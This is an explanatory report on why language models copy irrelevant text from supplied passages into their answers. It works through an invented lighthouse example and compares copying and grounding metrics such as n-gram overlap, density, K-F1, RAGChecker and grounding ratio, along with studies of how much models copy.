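# Why language models copy irrelevant passages from their context into their outputs

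## What it means for a model to copy an irrelevant passage

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often give the model a request along with a document, such as a contract to answer questions about, a report to summarise, or a page returned by a search engine. The output should draw on the parts of the document that are relevant to the request. Irrelevant copying is when the output also repeats, word for word or nearly so, sentences from the document that have nothing to do with the request, as sometimes happens.

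In this report, the *supporting passage* is the text a model is given to write from. The *key evidence* is the part of that passage the answer needs, and the rest is *distractor text*. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Copy Less, Ground More*, a study of long prompts, and conclude that copying is harmful only when the model copies without regard to which part of the passage matters.

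Some supporting passages come from the user, and many now come from a search system. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of an actor who died after the model was trained. A user could find the actor's Wikipedia page and paste it into the prompt. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software searches a database, the web or an index of passages and adds the best matches to the prompt. Either way, somebody or something has to choose what goes into the reply. *Document grounded generation* (Prabhumoye, 2021) makes that choice part of the task by requiring the new text to fit what came before it and carry the most salient information from the document, so a system that repeats whatever the document contains does only part of the task.

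### How a model writes from a passage

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The passage and the question usually reach it as one long sequence, and from that sequence it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. It adds one token, computes again, and continues until it produces a special token that ends the output. The probability of a whole sentence is therefore a product:

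P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the sentence. Each factor depends on the tokens already written. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research which found that when the beginning of a sequence recurs in a prompt, a model tends to continue it the same way as the first time, even if the tokens are random. So once an output has reproduced the first half of a sentence from the passage, the model is more likely to reproduce the second half.

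Training sets the model's probabilities, starting with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model to give high probability to each successive token of a very large body of text. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this encourages plausible text in general and does not directly aim at accuracy about a particular document. Developers then fine-tune the model on example prompts paired with *reference answers*, usually written by people. Fine-tuning also uses likelihood, and the penalty for each reference token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.05 gives about 3. The penalty itself does not favour or discourage copying, so training makes repetition more probable if the reference answers repeat the passage and rewording more probable if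 they reword it.

Many developers also train the model with *reinforcement learning*. The model writes complete outputs, a program or a second model gives each one a score called the *reward*, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. A simple reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so an extra sentence does not lower the reward if the final answer is correct.

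The trained model outputs only probabilities, so a *decoding* rule picks the tokens. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

### The Aldwick lighthouse

This section and the measurements that follow use an invented example. Someone asks, "When did the Aldwick lighthouse become electric?" The supporting passage reads, "The Aldwick lighthouse was built in 1861 by local masons. It was converted to electric light in 1932. The nearby harbour hosts a herring festival every August." The reference answer is "It went electric in 1932." Output A copies the second sentence of the passage, and output B copies the second and third. The table lists them with three other replies a model might give.

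| Output | What it illustrates | Does the passage support it? | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "It was converted to electric light in 1932." | Useful quotation | Yes | Yes |
| B: "It was converted to electric light in 1932. The nearby harbour hosts a herring festival every August." | Irrelevant copying | Yes | Yes, with a surplus sentence |
| "It went electric in 1932, and each August there is a festival for herring down at the port." | Irrelevant paraphrase | Yes | Yes, with a surplus clause |
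| "It went electric in 1861." | Distraction, if the first sentence caused the error | No | Wrongly |
| "It went electric in 1932, when the last keeper retired." | Unsupported invention | Only the date | Yes, with a made-up detail |

Output A copies every word it contains, and there is nothing wrong with it. Some work requires an exact copy. A lawyer needs the clause as the parties signed it, and a single wrong character makes an API key useless. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, tested models on reproducing spans of contracts, scientific articles and code, and found that they still fail surprisingly often. Common failures included slips in the middle of the span and what they call boundary overruns, where the model keeps copying past the end of the span.

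Output B looks like a boundary overrun. After "1932." the model could have ended its reply, but it continued with "The", the next word of the passage. The same researchers examined how close such decisions were in one model, Qwen3-8B. Within a correctly copied span, the next source token usually scored far above the alternatives, but at an overrun it was often only slightly ahead. The comparison is loose because they asked for exact copies and the lighthouse question does not. Still, it suggests that a sentence about herring can get into a reply without scoring far above the alternatives.

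The reworded festival clause wastes the reader's time as much as the copied sentence does, but researchers need to treat it separately because a program that searches for matching strings of words will find the copied sentence and may miss the paraphrase. Irrelevant copying includes only the irrelevant material that keeps the source's wording, so a model that rarely does it may still stray from the point.

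*Distraction* is a loss of accuracy caused by distractor text, whether or not the model copies any of it. A reader can see irrelevant copying by comparing the passage with the output, but establishing distraction requires a test of cause. To establish that the first sentence led the model to answer "1861", one has to remove that sentence, ask again and get the right date. Copying can also occur without distraction, as in Output B, which copies distractor text and gives the correct year. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports the reverse case. A model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages, but when given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs and copied nothing. The setup included an instruction to answer only from the passages, which explains the refusals better than any confusion over the passages' content.

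Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, make the same distinction using probabilities. Suppose the prompt contains "Paris is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" They measure how much more probable the sentence about Paris becomes just because it appeared in the prompt (*contextual entrainment*), and separately how much its presence changes the probability of other replies, such as the correct one about Japan.

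Distractor text here means text that the answer does not need. Such passages can differ in their effects. Niu and colleagues point out that, for a question about which continent Greece is on, "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia" and "Greece is in Asia" all lack the correct answer, yet they are likely to affect a model very differently. Distractor text can even help the model, although it still doesn't belong in the reply. When the researchers gave a model the words "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its leading continuations included "love" and "football", but when they put a sentence about Russian in front, the leading continuations shifted to Spanish.

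The retired keeper is a different kind of error, because the passage doesn't mention one. Researchers usually call such additions hallucinations, and a lot of work on supporting passages has aimed to prevent them. That aim has shaped how people judge outputs, in a way that favors output B.

### Faithful and still faulty

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the supporting passage backs up what an output says. Output B is perfectly faithful. In one prompt for their judging models, Jacovi and colleagues ask for a label on every sentence of a response: "supported", "unsupported", "contradictory", or a fourth label for sentences that need no support, such as greetings. Both sentences of output B get the label "supported", and in each case the excerpt that proves it is the sentence itself. Copying is the surest way to get that label because a verbatim sentence, unlike a paraphrase, can hardly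 misstate the passage unless it loses its meaning outside its original place.

Because a faithful response can still fail the user, these researchers added a second check for whether it meets the request. All their examples of disqualified responses are too vague, such as a summary of a report on wind energy that says only that wind is renewable and clean but has "some challenges too". A response is disqualified only if all three judging models find major issues in how it follows the instructions. A judge might well count the herring festival as a minor issue, and then output B would pass. The successor benchmark, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), led by Tao, Das, Haas and Goldshtein, changed the judging models but kept this arrangement, again with short and evasive answers as the stated concern.

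The blind spot comes partly from vocabulary. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an assessment of AI tools for legal research, observes that computer scientists use "groundedness" for adherence to the source documents "regardless of the relevance or accuracy of the provided documents". It uses a stricter definition, under which a response that relies on an inapplicable legal source is "misgrounded". Output B would not count as misgrounded even under this definition, because the passage about the lighthouse is a suitable source and the problem lies in only one of its sentences.

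Checking that the right content is present does not help either. In an experiment reported in *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), ten models with access to a reference corpus included about 92% of the names that a good answer should contain. A verbatim copy of everything the models had been shown scored 96.4%. *The Copy Ceiling* states that this does not make the copy a better answer, because the score does not measure concision or precision. An output can therefore do well on faithfulness and completeness by repeating the whole passage, and a judge has to check specifically for surplus text.

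### Early descriptions

The problem is older than today's chatbots. In *DEEPCOPY*, Yavuz, Chao and colleagues (2019) worked with small dialogue models that had to talk as a person described in about five sentences, such as "I have a pet parrot named Tasha". Some of the models had a copy mechanism, which at each step blends the probability of generating a word from the vocabulary with the probability of copying one from the input. One baseline received a single sentence from the description, the one that shared the most distinctive words with the recent conversation.

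The copy mechanism brought no clear gain in this baseline's automatic scores. BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 3.35 to 3.17. When the researchers instead chose the persona sentence by looking at the real reply, which no working system could do, BLEU rose with copying from 4.02 to 4.54. They suggested that word matching often picks the wrong sentence and that the model "might end up copying irrelevant tokens", but they did not count such tokens. The human ratings complicate this explanation, since judges found the baseline's replies more appropriate with copying than without, at 3.60 against 3.08 on a five-point scale.

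Their error analysis of their own model, which could copy from all the persona sentences, is more direct evidence that a model can insert supplied facts where they don't belong. Some of the model's poorly rated replies repeated a fact that the speaker had used one turn earlier, and in others the inserted fact broke the flow of the conversation. People in the same dataset used a fact from their persona in only 49% of their replies.

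Two years later, in *RetGen*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained a text generator together with the retriever that supplied it with Wikipedia passages. The failures they listed included irrelevant retrieved information entering the output and the generator using the wrong part of a relevant passage. In one example, a Reddit user remarks that the chess grandmaster Bobby Fischer died at 64, the number of squares on a chessboard. The retriever returned a general outline of chess instead of the article on Fischer, and the reply described "a board of 64 pieces, with one king, one queen, two knights". The list of pieces echoes the outline, but the 64 pieces are invented, so the reply mixes loose reuse with error rather than copying verbatim. The researchers wrote that such problems "do not dominate" in their experiments, but gave no rate. One of their measures could not have exposed these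 problems, because it counts how many of a passage's keywords appear in the output and, as they acknowledge, ignores whether those words are relevant, so it would score output B above output A.

Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2022) came closer to identifying a cause in *Reason first, then respond*. They trained a dialogue model on conversations in which the supplied knowledge was always right for the reply, and it learned to be "very confident" in putting whatever it received into its output. In a conversation about huskies, they gave it a made-up sentence about companies like Starbucks using the dogs to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic. The model replied that huskies work as delivery dogs for companies such as Starbucks. This is unsurprising with likelihood training, because the model had no examples from which to learn to leave a supplied sentence out.

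The problem persists with long prompts because most of the text is irrelevant to any one question. Fang and colleagues found that all seven models they tested copied more of the prompt into their written reasoning as the prompt grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The problem also persists with retrieval because search systems cannot always return relevant documents, and even a relevant document can contain irrelevant passages, such as the one about the herring festival on the lighthouse page.

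## How copying is measured against the source and against reference answers

To measure irrelevant copying, researchers must show that an output took its wording from the supporting passage and that the answer did not need that wording. A program can check for copied wording by comparing strings. Checking whether the answer needed it is harder, because someone has to mark the key evidence in the passage or write a reference answer. Most published measures check only for copied wording, and several give the same score to the useful quotation about the lighthouse (output A) and the reply that adds the herring festival (output B).

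In the formulas below, x is the source text, y is the output, and |y| is the number of words in y. Researchers usually count tokens, but in the worked examples we count words and ignore punctuation and capitalization.

### Counting shared wording

The *n-gram overlap rate* comes from sliding a window of n words along the output, one word at a time, and counting how many of the windows also occur somewhere in the source. In the form that Fang and colleagues use, it is:

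Overlapₙ(y‖x) = (number of n-word windows of y that occur in x) ÷ (|y| − n + 1)

Output B has 17 words and so 15 three-word windows, from "It was converted" to "festival every August". All 15 occur in the passage, so its rate is 100%. Output A has six windows, and its rate is also 100%.

Three-word phrases often recur in unrelated texts, so Fang and colleagues use three-token windows (n = 3) to measure the overall volume of copying and ten-token windows (n = 10) to detect long spans that are unlikely to match by accident. Longer windows miss more copied text that has been lightly edited. Changing one word in the middle of a copied paragraph stops three windows from matching when n is 3 and ten when n is 10.

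Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a collection of 1.3 million news articles with summaries by the publishers' own staff, proposed two measures that need no fixed window. Their program reads a summary from left to right. At each position it looks for the longest run of words that also occurs in the article, marks the run as a *fragment*, and continues after it. A word with no match counts as new. With |f| for the length of a fragment, and the sums running over all fragments:

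Coverage = (1 ÷ |y|) × Σ |f|

Density = (1 ÷ |y|) × Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to a fragment shared with the article. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. In the *Newsroom* example, a ten-word summary with fragments of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16) ÷ 10 = 2.5. If the same seven words formed one continuous run, coverage would stay at 0.7 and density would rise to 4.9. If each of the seven were a separate fragment, density would drop to 0.7. Density therefore distinguishes copying phrases from using the article's vocabulary.

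When an output is one continuous extract, though, its density equals its length, which is 8 words for output A and 17 for output B. A useful 17-word quotation would score the same as B. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies both formulas to model answers and treats high values as a sign of faithfulness. It measures relevance separately, by comparing numerical representations of the meaning of the question and the answer.

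Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, study *knowledge regurgitation*, in which a model inserts supplied knowledge into a reply verbatim without fitting it to the conversation. *Dup-n* is the share of replies in a dataset that have at least one run of n words in common with the one piece of knowledge that suits the reply. A reply counts once towards Dup-16 whether it copies 16 words or 60, so the measure shows how often replies copy long runs, not how much text they copy. Any shared run of 32 words contains a shared run of 16, so Dup-32 can never exceed Dup-16. The published figures for LLaMA-7B are 37.34% for Dup-32 and 34.21% for Dup-16, so at least one of them must be wrong.

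The same researchers also use the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. Their *PLCS* is its share of the reply, averaged over the dataset:

PLCS = average of |LCS(y, x)| ÷ |y|

Because PLCS allows gaps, it still detects copying after a model has dropped or replaced a few words. However, short replies can get misleadingly high scores. The reference answer "It went electric in 1932" scores 0.8 because four of its five words ("it", "electric", "in" and "1932") appear in the passage in that order, although its longest continuous match is two words.

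Other measures ignore word order. *K-Precision*, which *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) proposes, is the share of the output's words that appear in the supplied knowledge. *Knowledge-F1* (K-F1) combines it with K-Recall, the share of the knowledge's words that appear in the output:

K-Precision = shared words ÷ |y|

K-Recall = shared words ÷ |x|

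K-F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (|y| + |x|)

K-F1 rises as an output includes more of the passage. Output A shares 8 words with the 27-word passage, for a K-F1 of 16/35, or 0.46. Output B, which adds the herring festival, scores 34/44, or 0.77. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* rejects K-F1 for this kind of task because an answer should be able to use part of a passage without repeating the rest. In its test on 544 responses, K-Precision had a rank correlation of 0.50 with human judgements of whether the passage fully supported the response, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4 as a judge and −0.10 for K-F1. However, K-Precision is 1 for both outputs. It is also 1 for the false sentence "It was converted to electric light in 1861", because every word in it occurs in the passage.

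Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, wanted a warning sign for replies that only repeat the supplied knowledge, which they write "defeats the purpose of using a generative LM". Their measure, *K-Copy*, uses the Levenshtein distance (LD), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other:

K-Copy = 1 − LD(y, x) ÷ max(|y|, |x|)

Identical texts score 1, and Choi and colleagues suggest that a value of 70% or more may mean a less useful reply. That threshold suits short pieces of knowledge, which a model can repeat in full. With a longer passage, K-Copy mostly reflects the output's length relative to the passage's. If the output is one continuous extract, the distance is the number of words left out, and K-Copy is |y| ÷ |x|. Counted in words, this is 17/27, or 0.63, for output B. The same 17 words copied from a thousand-word document would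 score 0.017.

The table applies these measures to the lighthouse example. It covers outputs A and B, the reply that rewords the festival sentence ("It went electric in 1932, and each August there is a festival for herring down at the port"), and a reply that repeats the whole passage. It omits Dup-n because that measure describes a dataset, not a single reply.

| Measure | Output A | Output B | Reworded festival | Whole passage |
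|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word overlap rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Density | 8 | 17 | 0.61 | 27 |
| PLCS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| K-Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| K-F1 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| K-Copy | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

### Quotation, paraphrase and chance

Outputs A and B differ only in density, K-F1 and K-Copy, and those differences come from B's length. These formulas don't use the question, so they cannot distinguish a clause that a lawyer asked for from an irrelevant sentence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that people also repeat specialist knowledge and famous quotations word for word, though less often in casual conversation. They therefore compare models with human replies in the same dataset instead of treating every copied phrase as a fault. This comparison gives a sensible target for the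 average amount of copying, but it cannot identify which copied sentences were irrelevant.

Paraphrase causes the opposite error. The reply that rewords the festival sentence has a three-word overlap of zero, even though it contains a surplus clause. Its coverage and K-Precision are 0.5, but more than half of the matching words are "it", "in", "a", "the" or part of the date the user asked for. If overlap falls after a change to a model, the model may therefore be leaving out more irrelevant material, or only rewording more of it.

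Some matches are accidental, and longer sources produce more of them. *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (2020) pairs short human-written summaries of news events with collections of articles. As the collections grow, coverage rises until nearly all the words of a summary tend to occur somewhere in the articles. The summaries stay the same, so coverage rises because there is more text to match. Long copied runs are still less common than in MultiNews, another news dataset, which suggests that high coverage alone is weak evidence of copying.

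Some of the rise in three-token matches that Fang and colleagues observed between prompts of 8,000 and 64,000 tokens could be accidental, so their ten-token figures are better evidence that models copied more.

### Dividing the passage into key evidence and distractor text

Fang and colleagues bring in relevance by splitting the source into two parts and measuring the output's overlap with each. Their *grounding ratio* is:

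r = Overlap₁₀(y‖key evidence) ÷ Overlap₁₀(y‖distractor text)

Both overlap rates have the same denominator, the number of windows in the output, so their ratio is one count of matching windows divided by the other. The lighthouse sentences are too short for ten-word windows, so this example uses three-word windows. Of output B's 15 windows, 6 match the key sentence and 7 match distractor text. The other two, "in 1932 the" and "1932 the nearby", span both sentences and match neither. The ratio is 6/15 divided by 7/15, which is 6/7, or about 0.86.

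The ratio is undefined for output A, which contains nothing irrelevant. All six of its windows match the key sentence and none match distractor text, so the calculation would divide by zero. The reworded festival clause has no ratio either, because it has no matching windows, even though the whole clause is irrelevant. Anyone who averages the ratio over many outputs has to decide how to handle both cases.

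Window length also causes a problem at the edges of the evidence. The key sentence has only eight words, so it contains no ten-word window. Output B has eight such windows, all of which cross the boundary between the sentences, so its ten-word overlap is 100% with the whole passage but zero with each part separately. Longer pieces of evidence are affected less, but they still lose the windows that cross their edges.

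A more serious problem is that distractor text is usually far longer than the key evidence, which lowers the ratio even when a model has no preference for distractor text. A reply that repeats the whole lighthouse passage has 6 windows in the key sentence and 15 in the two distractor sentences, for a ratio of 0.4. If the key evidence filled 1% of a long prompt, a model that copied everything would have a ratio of about 0.01. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a model favours irrelevant text, and ratios from prompts of very different lengths are not comparable.

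Dividing each count by the number of windows available in that part of the passage would correct for this. Output B copies all 6 key windows and 7 of the 15 distractor windows, so its corrected ratio would be about 2.1, while the whole-passage reply's would be exactly 1. Fang and colleagues largely avoid the problem in their main comparison, which compares correct and incorrect answers at a single prompt length. The correct answers had higher ratios, which a difference in prompt length cannot explain.

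Phrases that occur in both parts of the passage count toward both overlaps in the ratio. When the researchers later turn these overlaps into a training reward, they exclude such phrases from the penalty for copying distractor text.

Computing the ratio also requires knowing where the key evidence is. Here, a program generated the arithmetic problems and their filler and recorded the position of every relevant condition. Ordinary documents have no such record, so most researchers use a reference answer instead.

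### Comparing the output with a reference answer

Word-level *recall* is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the output. *Precision* is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference answer, and *F1* combines the two:

Recall = shared words ÷ |reference|

Precision = shared words ÷ |y|

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (|y| + |reference|)

The reference answer for the lighthouse, "It went electric in 1932", has five words.

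| Output | Words | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 8 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Output B | 17 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Reworded festival | 18 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Whole passage | 27 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| "It went electric in 1861." | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Outputs A and B both contain four of the five reference words, all but "went", and so does a copy of the whole passage. Extra text cannot lower recall, so recall alone cannot detect irrelevant copying. F1 falls as the extra text grows, from 0.62 for A to 0.36 for B, but it would fall just as far if the nine additional words were a helpful explanation. The reply with the wrong year also has the highest F1 in the table.

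*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* favours recall for judging correctness. Across 1,200 responses, recall had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human judgements, against 0.47 for F1. Of 448 responses that people had accepted as correct despite an F1 of 0.3 or less, about 61% were merely more elaborate than the reference answer.

This is good evidence that F1 is too harsh on long answers, but it does not show that the additions were welcome. In the study, correctness depends only on the part of a response that directly addresses the question. If someone asks for the capital of Canada and the model adds Ottawa's population, the addition does not affect correctness, and the researchers check separately whether the passage supports it. Under these rules, output B is correct because it gives the date and faithful because the passage mentions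 the festival. Recall scores agree with human judgments of correctness partly because surplus text affects neither.

### When a copy outscores the models

*The Copy Ceiling*, dated 29 September 2026, shows how far one can get on recall by copying. Its system retrieves extracts from a structured collection of 8,146 concepts and puts them in the prompt. The test has 510 questions, such as what a given concept requires, and the correct answers are names of other concepts in the collection. For each question, the *copy baseline* is the recall that a verbatim copy of the extract would achieve:

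copy baseline = target names present in the extract ÷ all target names

A program can compute the score by looking for the names, without using a language model. Averaged over the questions, the copy scored 96.4%, and the ten models scored about 92% with the extracts. Each model scored between 2.2 and 6.7 percentage points below the copy. Without the extracts, the models averaged only 26.5%.

The paper recommends reporting four counts alongside the average, because a single score can hide omissions that additions cancel out. Ten models and 1,136 target names make 11,360 cases:

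| | Name in the answer | Name missing from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the extract | 9,865 | 735 |
| Name missing from the extract | 3 | 757 |

A model supplied a target name that was missing from its extract in only three cases, and a later check found that none of those three answers stated the relation the question asked about. The models scored below the baseline almost entirely because they left out names that the extracts contained.

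The result does not show that the models failed to reason. In the paper's example, one fact links Project A to Module B, and a second links Module B to Component C. A model asked for the component behind the project has to connect the two facts, but the name "Component C" is already in the extract, so an answer copied without reasoning gets the same recall as a well-reasoned one.

Not all of the 735 omissions are mistakes, either. For 45 of the questions, any one of several names is acceptable, but the names a model leaves out still count as omissions. Some of the other omissions may be the result of sensible selection, which a model can't do if it copies the entire extract.

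The experiment does not measure whether the models copy irrelevant text. It counts only the target names that appear in the answer. The program credits a name if 80% of its longer words appear anywhere in the answer, even in a denial, so a name can get credit without a correct statement around it. This was rare in a sample of 240 credited names that had been in the extracts, where a judging model found that 233 of the answers stated the relation the question asked about.

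In a separate test of answer quality on 114 questions, a judging model rated one model's answers 0.27 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5 when the answering model had access to the retrieval system. The extracts were therefore useful, even though the recall figures could not show that the models did more than copy them.

### Checking claims instead of words

Comparing statements instead of words avoids the problem of paraphrase. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to break the output and the reference answer into short factual claims and to check which texts support each claim. The model being tested receives its source passages as *chunks*, pieces of documents with a fixed length, 300 tokens by default. A chunk counts as relevant if it supports at least one claim in the reference answer.

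Precision is the share of the output's claims that the reference answer supports, and faithfulness is the share that the chunks support. The researchers then sort the claims that the reference answer does not support according to where they could have come from:

- *Relevant noise sensitivity* is the share of the output's claims that are missing from the reference answer but present in a relevant chunk.
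- *Irrelevant noise sensitivity* is the share that are missing from the reference answer but present in an irrelevant chunk.
- *Hallucination* is the share that are missing from both the reference answer and the chunks.

Suppose the lighthouse passage is a single chunk, which counts as relevant because it contains the date, and the language model extracts one claim from each sentence of output B. The date claim matches the reference answer and the festival claim does not, so output B has a precision of 0.5, a faithfulness of 1 and a relevant noise sensitivity of 0.5. The output with the reworded festival clause gets the same scores, while output A has a precision of 1 and a noise sensitivity of 0. The reply that invents a retired keeper also has a precision of 0.5, but its extra claim counts as hallucination, which word-level F1 does not distinguish from copied noise.

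Ru and colleagues call claims that are missing from the reference answer "incorrect", even true ones such as the sentence about the herring festival. Their noise scores combine true but irrelevant statements, false statements from bad sources, and useful details that the writer of the reference answer left out. The scores therefore depend on how detailed the reference answers are. In most of the benchmark's ten subject areas, GPT-4 wrote the long reference answers by expanding short human ones, and more detailed expansions would have reduced the measured noise.

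"Relevant" and "irrelevant" also describe the chunk rather than the claim. The festival counts as relevant noise only because it shares a chunk with the date. If the software had cut the document after "1932", the same output would have an irrelevant noise sensitivity of 0.5.

Across eight combinations of search method and language model, relevant noise sensitivity ranged from 26% to 37% and irrelevant noise sensitivity from 3.5% to 6.1%. The researchers conclude that models treat a relevant chunk as reliable throughout and mostly disregard irrelevant ones. The number of chunks of each kind cannot explain the gap, since only 52% to 62% of them were relevant. But a chunk that contains part of the answer is also more likely to contain other details worth mentioning, so some of this "noise" may be information a user would want.

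To validate the method, annotators compared 280 pairs of responses. The claim-based scores correlated with their overall preferences at 0.62, compared with 0.43 for ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. The correlation between the annotators themselves was 0.70. The annotators could see GPT-4 critiques comparing each response with the reference answer, which may have biased them towards a method that uses the same reference. They rated correctness, completeness and overall quality, but did not rate irrelevant material separately.

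A claim-based score also doesn't measure wording, so it counts copied and reworded noise the same way. To isolate irrelevant copying, a researcher would have to find the surplus claims and then check whether the sentences that express them match the passage.

### A stricter definition of grounding

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, Lee, Joo and colleagues (2023) object to the common practice of calling an output well grounded if it contains the right answer or agrees with some part of the context. They imagine a company that uses a model to answer questions about job applicants' CVs. One reply leaves out an important qualification, and another adds a fact that is not in the CV. Both replies could pass the usual test, even though each would be unfair to an applicant.

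Under their definition, a model truly grounds its output when it uses all the necessary knowledge in the context and adds no knowledge from outside it. The unit of knowledge is the *atomic fact*, a short sentence with one piece of information. "Napoleon is a French general" contains two, that he is French and that he is a general. Annotators mark the facts that an answer needs as *gold*. The score is the F1 of these two quantities:

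Precision = facts in the output that the context contains ÷ all facts in the output

Recall = gold facts that the output contains ÷ all gold facts

Measuring an answer's grounding in the source catches failures that checking for the right answer misses. Two 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 included the right answer about equally often (82% and 85%), but their grounding scores were 26 and 56 because the lower-scoring version wrote long replies with material from outside the context.

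The paper defines precision by comparing the output with the whole context, which includes the festival. Output B contains the one fact the answer needs and nothing that is missing from the passage, so it gets full marks on both precision and recall. The definition penalizes omission and invention, but not copying irrelevant material from the context.

The paper's discussion of its results is harder to reconcile with this. When the researchers added distractor documents, precision fell more than recall in models trained to follow instructions. They interpret the fall as a sign that these models used "knowledge beyond the gold contexts" (gold contexts are the documents that contain the answer). That interpretation works if precision is measured against those documents alone. If it is measured against everything in the prompt, as in the formula, a fact copied from a distractor document counts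 as supported, so the fall must come from facts that are in none of the documents.

Even a comparison with the gold documents alone would not penalise output B, because the festival and the date are in the same document. To penalise the mention of the festival, precision would have to count only the gold facts as acceptable. The dataset already marks these facts, so this version would need no new annotation.

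## How much models copy in replies, search answers and long reasoning

A copying rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. The early studies compared models with human writers, and the models copied far more.

### Models and human writers

*Get To The Point* (2017) describes a news summarisation model with about 21 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. Like the *DEEPCOPY* dialogue models, it could generate each word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source. It copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the reference summaries. The rest of the time, the model shortened sentences, dropped clauses or joined fragments from different places.

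The program also copied more in use than in training. The average weight it gave to generating a word rather than copying one was 0.53 by the end of training, but only 0.17 on new articles. The researchers think this is because the program received the reference summary word by word during training, but had to continue from its own words on new articles. On those articles it mostly copied, and the weight on generating was highest at the start of a sentence, at the joins between fragments, and where a full stop ended a copied sentence early.

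ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, did little to reward rewording. Returning the first three sentences of every article scored 40.3, while the program scored 39.5. For a story about people smugglers, the reference summary was "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". *Get To The Point* offers "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" as a valid alternative, which would score zero because it shares no words with the reference.

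News articles tend to open with their most important facts, so many of the copied sentences may well have belonged in the summaries. The same caution applies to a later comparison by Yang and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of human conversations that draw on sentences from Wikipedia. They gave each model the one sentence that suited the next reply and compared the model's reply with the one the person had written.

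| Writer | Replies sharing a 16-word run with the sentence | Replies sharing a 32-word run | Share of the reply's words found in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.5% | 2.4% | 47.8% |
| T5-base | 72.8% | 61.8% | 82.3% |
| T5-large | 66.3% | 57.6% | 80.0% |
| BART-base | 70.6% | 61.8% | 81.7% |
| BART-large | 54.9% | 46.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT2-large | 45.5% | 40.5% | 71.1% |
| GPT2-xl | 54.5% | 48.2% | 74.8% |

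The table leaves out LLaMA-7B because its published figures contradict each other. Size had no consistent effect among the other models, since the larger T5 and BART models copied less than the smaller ones and the larger GPT-2 model copied more. People's replies varied much more than the models' did, with some using almost none of the sentence's words and others nearly all, while the models' replies clustered at the high end.

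The supplied sentence was always the right one, so these figures measure over-copying rather than copying of irrelevant text. The models repeated the sentence where a person would have adapted it to the conversation.

Both studies are now dated, and the gap between models and human writers has narrowed a great deal. *SCURank* (2026) reports Grusky and colleagues' measures, coverage and density, for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Summaries by nine large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had a coverage of 0.83 and a density of 2.70, compared with 0.81 and 2.07 for summaries written by people. The difference in density means that the copied run a word belonged to was, on average, less than one word longer in the models' summaries.

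Models trained to imitate those nine copied more. Their density averaged 9.32, more than three times that of the summaries they learned from, so good examples alone did not stop them from copying. Density also depended on how the training method ranked several candidate summaries to teach the model to prefer the better ones. It was 16.34 when the ranking used ROUGE and 5.97 when a GPT model did the ranking.

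*Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) found that models copied slightly more than researchers did when summarising scientific papers. It compared 35,626 one- or two-sentence summaries that researchers had written for the reference lists of academic articles with summaries of the same papers that five open-weight models wrote from the abstracts. About 4.9% of the three-word runs in the human summaries also occurred in the abstract, compared with 7.1% (Qwen3) to 12.1% (DeepSeek-R1) for the models. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers had presumably read the papers, while the models saw only the abstracts.

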